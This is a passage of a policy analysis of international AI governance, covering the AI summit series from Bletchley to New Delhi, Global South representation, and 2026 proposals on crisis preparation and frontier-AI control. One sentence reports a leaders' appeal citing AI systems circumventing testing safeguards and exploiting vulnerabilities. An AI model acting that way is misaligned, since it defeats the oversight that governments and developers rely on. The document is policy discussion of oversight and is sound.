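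Some of these objections are stronger than others. Households with few new agents nearby were a comparison group, and Suri and Jack found no sign that agents had favoured richer households before 2010. Failed businesses would also show up at least partly in family spending. Lost customers are a bigger problem. If a trader near an agent takes business from a neighbour farther away, the gap between them grows even though the area is no richer. Debt matters too, because borrowed money can raise spending for a while.

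*A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, a blog post, is milder in its criticism, calling the research strong and careful but its conclusion too bold for a single study. *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019), a replication, supports an earlier finding by the same economists that M-Pesa helps families cope with shocks, but it does not test the 2% figure.

M-Pesa probably helped many Kenyans, but the Seoul comment presents an uncertain estimate as an established result. The example also fits poorly with the demand for local control. Bateman and colleagues report that Vodafone owned 40% of Safaricom, the company behind M-Pesa, while the Kenyan government owned 35%, and that much of the profit went to shareholders abroad.

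### The essays of June 2024

A month after Seoul, Alex Krasodomski and colleagues took up the same concerns in an essay collection for Chatham House. In the foreword, Bronwen Maddox recalled that Sunak had used the Bletchley summit to interview Elon Musk. Maddox thought the scene showed a change in power, because an elected leader was looking to a technology executive for answers. In the introduction, Krasodomski called the governance of AI "insufficiently representative" and wrote that most of the world had too little influence on the technology its people use.

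The collection describes one form of exclusion as AI "colonialism". Developers train many models mainly on English text, so the models may work badly in other languages and fail to meet the needs of the people who speak them. In one essay, Arthur Gwagwa argues that AI systems should embed the values of historically oppressed people. In another, Kathleen Siminyu writes about AI that communities develop for themselves. The collection's examples of progress include BLOOM, an open-source language model from 2022 that works in 46 languages.

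These arguments are about who builds AI, so a seat at a summit would only partly address them. The collection itself offers perspectives from Africa, Europe, Latin America, Britain and the United States, but not Asia. Later research at the institute has partly filled that gap. The Commonwealth's *AI governance through a Commonwealth lens* (2025) reports on a Chatham House fellow's study of how Rwanda and Bangladesh are shaping AI governance.

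### From attendance to influence

One test in the Chatham House comment of 26 October 2023 was whether Bletchley would start a process that gave "due prominence to Global South voices" and to other countries with little AI capacity. The writer suggested that one of these countries might co-host a later summit.

Governments from the Global South were reasonably well represented from the start. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on Bletchley, names Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey as participants. It calls representation from the Global South outside governments "middling at best", because European and American research institutions, many with funding from big technology companies, dominated the list. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, also thought Bletchley included too narrow a range of voices.

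The Seoul summit was a step back for developing countries at the leaders' level. Kenya, Nigeria and others signed the ministers' statement, but none signed the leaders' declaration. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, used the summit to call for developing countries to be heard, which also helps China present itself as their ally against the United States.

India's summit in February 2026 came much closer to passing the test. India chose the themes and shifted the discussion from the safety of frontier models to the uses of AI in farming, health and education. The founder of an Indian education charity told Devex that the event had moved closer to the communities using AI most for development (*The Global South demands a voice on AI at India summit*).

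But India already has AI capacity. Singh and colleagues report that the summit brought more than $200 billion in investment announcements, and that India aimed to have 100,000 graphics processors by the end of 2026. None of the countries with little AI capacity that the 2023 comment referred to has hosted or co-hosted any of the four summits, and the next one is due in Geneva in 2027.

India obtained voluntary promises from thirteen companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They promised to test their systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures, and to publish information on how people use them. A separate charter on access to computing power, data and open-source models would matter more to countries that want to build their own AI, but only 25 countries and organisations had endorsed it.

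## Paris and New Delhi: whether summits can produce agreement

Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement in Paris, fifteen months after Britain started the summit series. Chatham House's staff left little on record about why. Chatham House's podcast *After Paris*, released on 14 February 2025, has no transcript. Its description lists the questions for Bronwen Maddox's three guests: what governments had agreed, why London and Washington had declined, and what would come next. The description contains no answer to the question in the subtitle, whether the two countries are "leaving Europe behind on AI".

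### Two different refusals

Britain and the United States gave nearly opposite reasons for rejecting the Paris statement. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out national security. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. If Britain meant what it said, a firmer text might have persuaded it to sign, but would probably have made the United States even less willing to do so.

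Some observers doubted that Britain had given all its reasons for the refusal. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed it partly to a wish to stay aligned with the United States. A year later, Wilkinson and colleagues, including Alex Krasodomski, wrote that the new British government had promised to regulate AI but had concentrated on winning American investment and bringing its business environment closer to America's. That is compatible with the Oxford institute's explanation, though they were describing British policy in general rather than the Paris refusal.

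According to CSIS, the size of the Paris summit, which had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors, who committed more than €109 billion. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence institute RUSI, drew a similar contrast between Bletchley and Seoul, which kept to safety and a limited guest list, and Paris, which France presented as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences. Size does not explain the American refusal very well, though, because Vance would have objected to regulation at a small summit too.

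### A crowded summit in New Delhi

*Do AI summits work?*, a Chatham House comment of 18 February 2026 whose author is unconfirmed, predicted useful conversations in New Delhi but no meaningful agreement on governance. The main reason it gave was that the summit had too many participants and "too many agendas".

India alone had several priorities. It wanted to sell Indian technology, show off government-backed models trained on Indian data, and offer other countries a partner besides the United States and China. It also had to worry about jobs, since automation threatens the outsourcing work that many Indians do for foreign companies. Safety had once been the summits' main focus, but now it competed for attention with promises to build more powerful AI and spread it faster.

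The writer does not explain exactly how a larger membership prevents agreement. The most likely reason is the one Wilkinson and colleagues describe at the UN, where everyone has to accept the same wording and negotiators risk settling on the "lowest common denominator". Adding topics makes this worse, because a host can announce progress on health or education and avoid the hardest subject.

The size of the New Delhi summit did not necessarily make it more open. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, put attendance at 600,000, more than double the official estimate beforehand. They also report complaints that companies had captured the event and that organisers had physically excluded civil society.

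The forecast was right but fairly safe, since no earlier summit had produced binding rules. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though the summit was the largest of the four, which complicates the argument about crowding. Crowding seems to limit how demanding a declaration can be more than it limits who will sign.

### Starting small

The writer's alternative is "splintering to scale", in which a small group of experts, or a group of neighbouring countries, develops and tests a solution. Countries known for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, then promote it, and governments adopt it more widely at a large summit.

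Some of this work is already under way. Scientists from rival countries, including China, meet at the yearly conference of an international association for safe and ethical AI. Other groups are drafting technical standards for AI safety or trying to agree on "red lines", meaning risks that no government should accept, such as help with bioterrorism. The writer hopes that meetings led by scientists will make the subject less political, as the International AI Safety Report has tried to do. The writer considers agreement on principles an optimistic outcome and thinks practical solutions are more likely.

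Agreement in a small meeting is hard to carry over to a large one. Experts can design a test for whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but someone must then make companies run it, and most frontier companies are American or Chinese. The writer accepts that many international efforts are a "non-starter" without Washington and Beijing. That applies to a meeting of twelve as much as to one of 600,000, unless the twelve only want to advise. The scientists' report went ahead without American backing, so a small expert process can survive a great power's absence, but the report imposes no obligations.

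Somebody also has to choose the members of small meetings. The writer warns that these meetings shouldn't repeat the unequal power that is already a problem in AI governance, but doesn't say how to avoid it. Whoever is present when a text is drafted has the most influence over it, and countries that see it later can often only accept or refuse it. The aviation model in the comment of 26 October 2023 has the same weakness.

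### Why agreement is so hard

The New Delhi comment ends by raising the possibility that a global AI crisis will come before effective rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published the following month, develops that idea at length. Wilkinson and colleagues think the present politics and economics of AI make binding coordination "close to impossible", and that better-designed summits will not change this. They think rapid progress may become possible only when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. They describe four barriers.

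The United States and China dominate AI, and neither has much reason to accept enforceable limits. American leaders can regulate their own companies but currently prefer not to. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast of $98 billion in Chinese AI investment for 2025, up 48%, and $110 billion of private investment in the United States. The two numbers measure different things, but they give an idea of the scale. Poorer countries and middle powers depend on the two countries for technology, which makes them less keen on strict rules.

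International institutions are also weak. The UN cannot override governments on technology, lacks technical staff and is cutting its budget. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies and agreements. The EU passed the most ambitious AI law, but many countries that might have copied it have turned elsewhere.

Private companies have far more money and information than the officials who might regulate them. An industry estimate puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues say, without giving a source, that major AI laboratories spend more than that in a week. The digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier.

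These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a regulator can test a model without building data centres. The more serious problem is that regulators cannot hire enough specialists or, in most cases, force companies to disclose their training data and safety results.

The last barrier is disagreement about facts. Trust in governments, media and scientific institutions has fallen in many democracies, and companies do most of the testing of their own models. Governments that cannot agree on what a model can do will struggle to agree on limits, and could not tell whether anyone was keeping to them.

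### Three past crises

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises to find out when a disaster leads to lasting rules. They chose cases with different kinds of response and drew on published work and interviews with crisis experts.

The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is their main example of successful cooperation. When American mortgage lending collapsed, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act, and people understood fairly well how trouble spread between banks. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum. They also agreed on Basel III, which sets rules on how much capital banks must hold. Under another reform, a bank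 that scores above a set threshold for importance to the financial system automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

WannaCry was a computer virus that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information quickly and informally, and Britain then centralised its response to such attacks. Much less changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan.

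Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, such as attacking hospitals. This part of their case is weak. They say themselves that UN experts had developed the relevant norms as early as 2015, so the attack can at most have strengthened support for them.

COVID-19 is a warning that countries can fail to cooperate even when they all have a reason to. Official figures put the death toll at more than 7 million, and estimates of all excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and people disputed both the origin of the virus and the advice of experts. The later Pandemic Agreement still contains no binding guidance on sharing vaccines fairly.

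From these cases they draw four factors: whether leaders present the event as a shared threat, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests stay aligned long enough for reforms to last. Prospects are best when a crisis has an obvious cause and harms all the major powers equally, in a field with trusted experts and existing ways to coordinate.

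### Does the argument hold?

Three cases cannot show how often crises lead to good rules. Estimating that would require a list of comparable crises, including forgotten ones that changed nothing, and a list of international agreements that governments reached without a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim to have done this. Of their three cases, one produced strong international rules, one mainly changed a single country, and one largely failed.

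The paper's own analysis also suggests that an AI crisis might go badly. The financial crisis led to reform partly because people agreed on what had happened. The fourth barrier it lists for AI is that governments don't agree on basic facts, which is close to what went wrong during the pandemic. If an AI system helped cause a market crash or a cyberattack, the company, its government and rival governments could easily argue about who was to blame. The harm might also fall mostly on one side, and the other might see an advantage in it.

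One example suggests that governments can agree without a crisis. American officials had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before other governments were ready for it. Countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016, after political opinion had shifted. Wilkinson and colleagues use this to show the value of a finished draft, but they name no disaster that changed governments' minds.

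The case for preparation is stronger than the prediction, because preparation is useful whether the opening comes from a disaster or a change of government. The paper calls its approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules in advance.

### What to prepare

They want governments to draft treaties now, in separate parts that can fit different emergencies. The treaties would include agreed red lines and the particular actions that crossing them would trigger. Harder questions about enforcement and cost could wait until governments were ready to sign. Organisations could also prepare without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis plans to financial shocks caused by AI.

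AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, with more money and closer contact with political leaders. Teams of experts from allied countries' institutes could diagnose a failure and help contain it. Each government would decide beforehand which events activate emergency powers, such as the power to demand data or temporarily restrict a system, and courts would supervise the use of those powers. Private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, would help prevent escalation.

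Companies would build "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and "kill switches", which pause it or shut it down. Companies would also share more information about failures. Other proposals include joint investigations into the cause of a crisis, practice exercises, and help for poorer countries so that richer countries do not again write the rules without them.

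Many of these plans depend on things the summits helped to create. The international network of safety institutes grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and Wilkinson and colleagues think it is the most likely host for the emergency teams. If crises mostly strengthen institutions that already exist, summits that help build them are worth holding even when their declarations are weak.

### Better-organised summits

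Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) had made a more hopeful proposal just before the Paris summit, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credited the early summits with real results and thought a better structure could protect them. The 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Scott Singer, several Chinese scholars and Google DeepMind staff, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

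Chatham House valued the regular schedule most. Companies had promised in Seoul to present their safety plans in Paris, so commitments made at one summit could be checked at the next. But the series depended on each host's energy, expertise and willingness to keep the same subject.

Velasco and colleagues therefore proposed two tracks. In one, countries with advanced AI would work with the leading companies on governing the most capable models. In the other, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. A small permanent staff would keep records and follow up on promises. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and countries would bid two years ahead to host. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits.

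This would relieve much of the crowding described in the New Delhi comment while keeping the large event. It would do little for countries outside the first track. Members of that track would choose the hosts, and only they could bid, so a country with little AI could take part in the second track but never host a summit. The arrangement might also give the United States and China a forum they found worth attending, but it could not make them accept limits there. Wilkinson and colleagues would say that the problem is what governments want, and that reorganising the summits would not change it.

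The organisers have not tried most of the proposed changes. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found in July 2026 that the series still had informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat, although governments had announced hosts through 2028. Whether better organisation would help, which Oxford and Chatham House disagree about, is therefore still untested.

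### Smaller groups and larger promises

Diplomacy on AI became much busier after March 2026. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, one of several meetings that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart at these meetings.

In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of their appeal, refers to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities". These incidents fell short of the global shock that Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind, but they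 seem to have prompted some governments to act. The same month, Donald Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the best test so far of what a smaller group can do. It came from a meeting hosted by the French president on 9 November, which about 50 people attended, many by video. The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers agreed to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate".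 Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris Call is more specific about frontier AI than the New Delhi declaration, and its shutdown and warning systems resemble what Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended. But it has no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power.

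Accounts of who signed differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. The American treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The smaller meeting produced a more detailed text, as the New Delhi comment had predicted, but without the consent of the United States and China, which the comment had called essential.

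Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He thought countries could start with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common methods to check the risks, and that the companies building these systems had to be accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

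Participants in Barbados also wanted regional pools of graphics processors to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. This was closer to what Chatham House's writers had asked for in 2024 than most summit texts have been, but the proposal had no budget. Guterres cannot make any government follow his timetable. If the United States and China did agree to such a framework by late 2027 without a major crisis, that would be strong evidence against the March paper.

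In September, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not use it to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help.

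By December, Krasodomski (2026) was recommending in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI. He added that Britain would need the United States and China. British officials already wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is far smaller than the New Delhi summit, includes both powers, and is the forum governments turned to in the 2008 financial crisis. But that crisis pushed governments to act, and in March Krasodomski and his co-authors had listed the G20 among the bodies that had made no substantial progress on AI.
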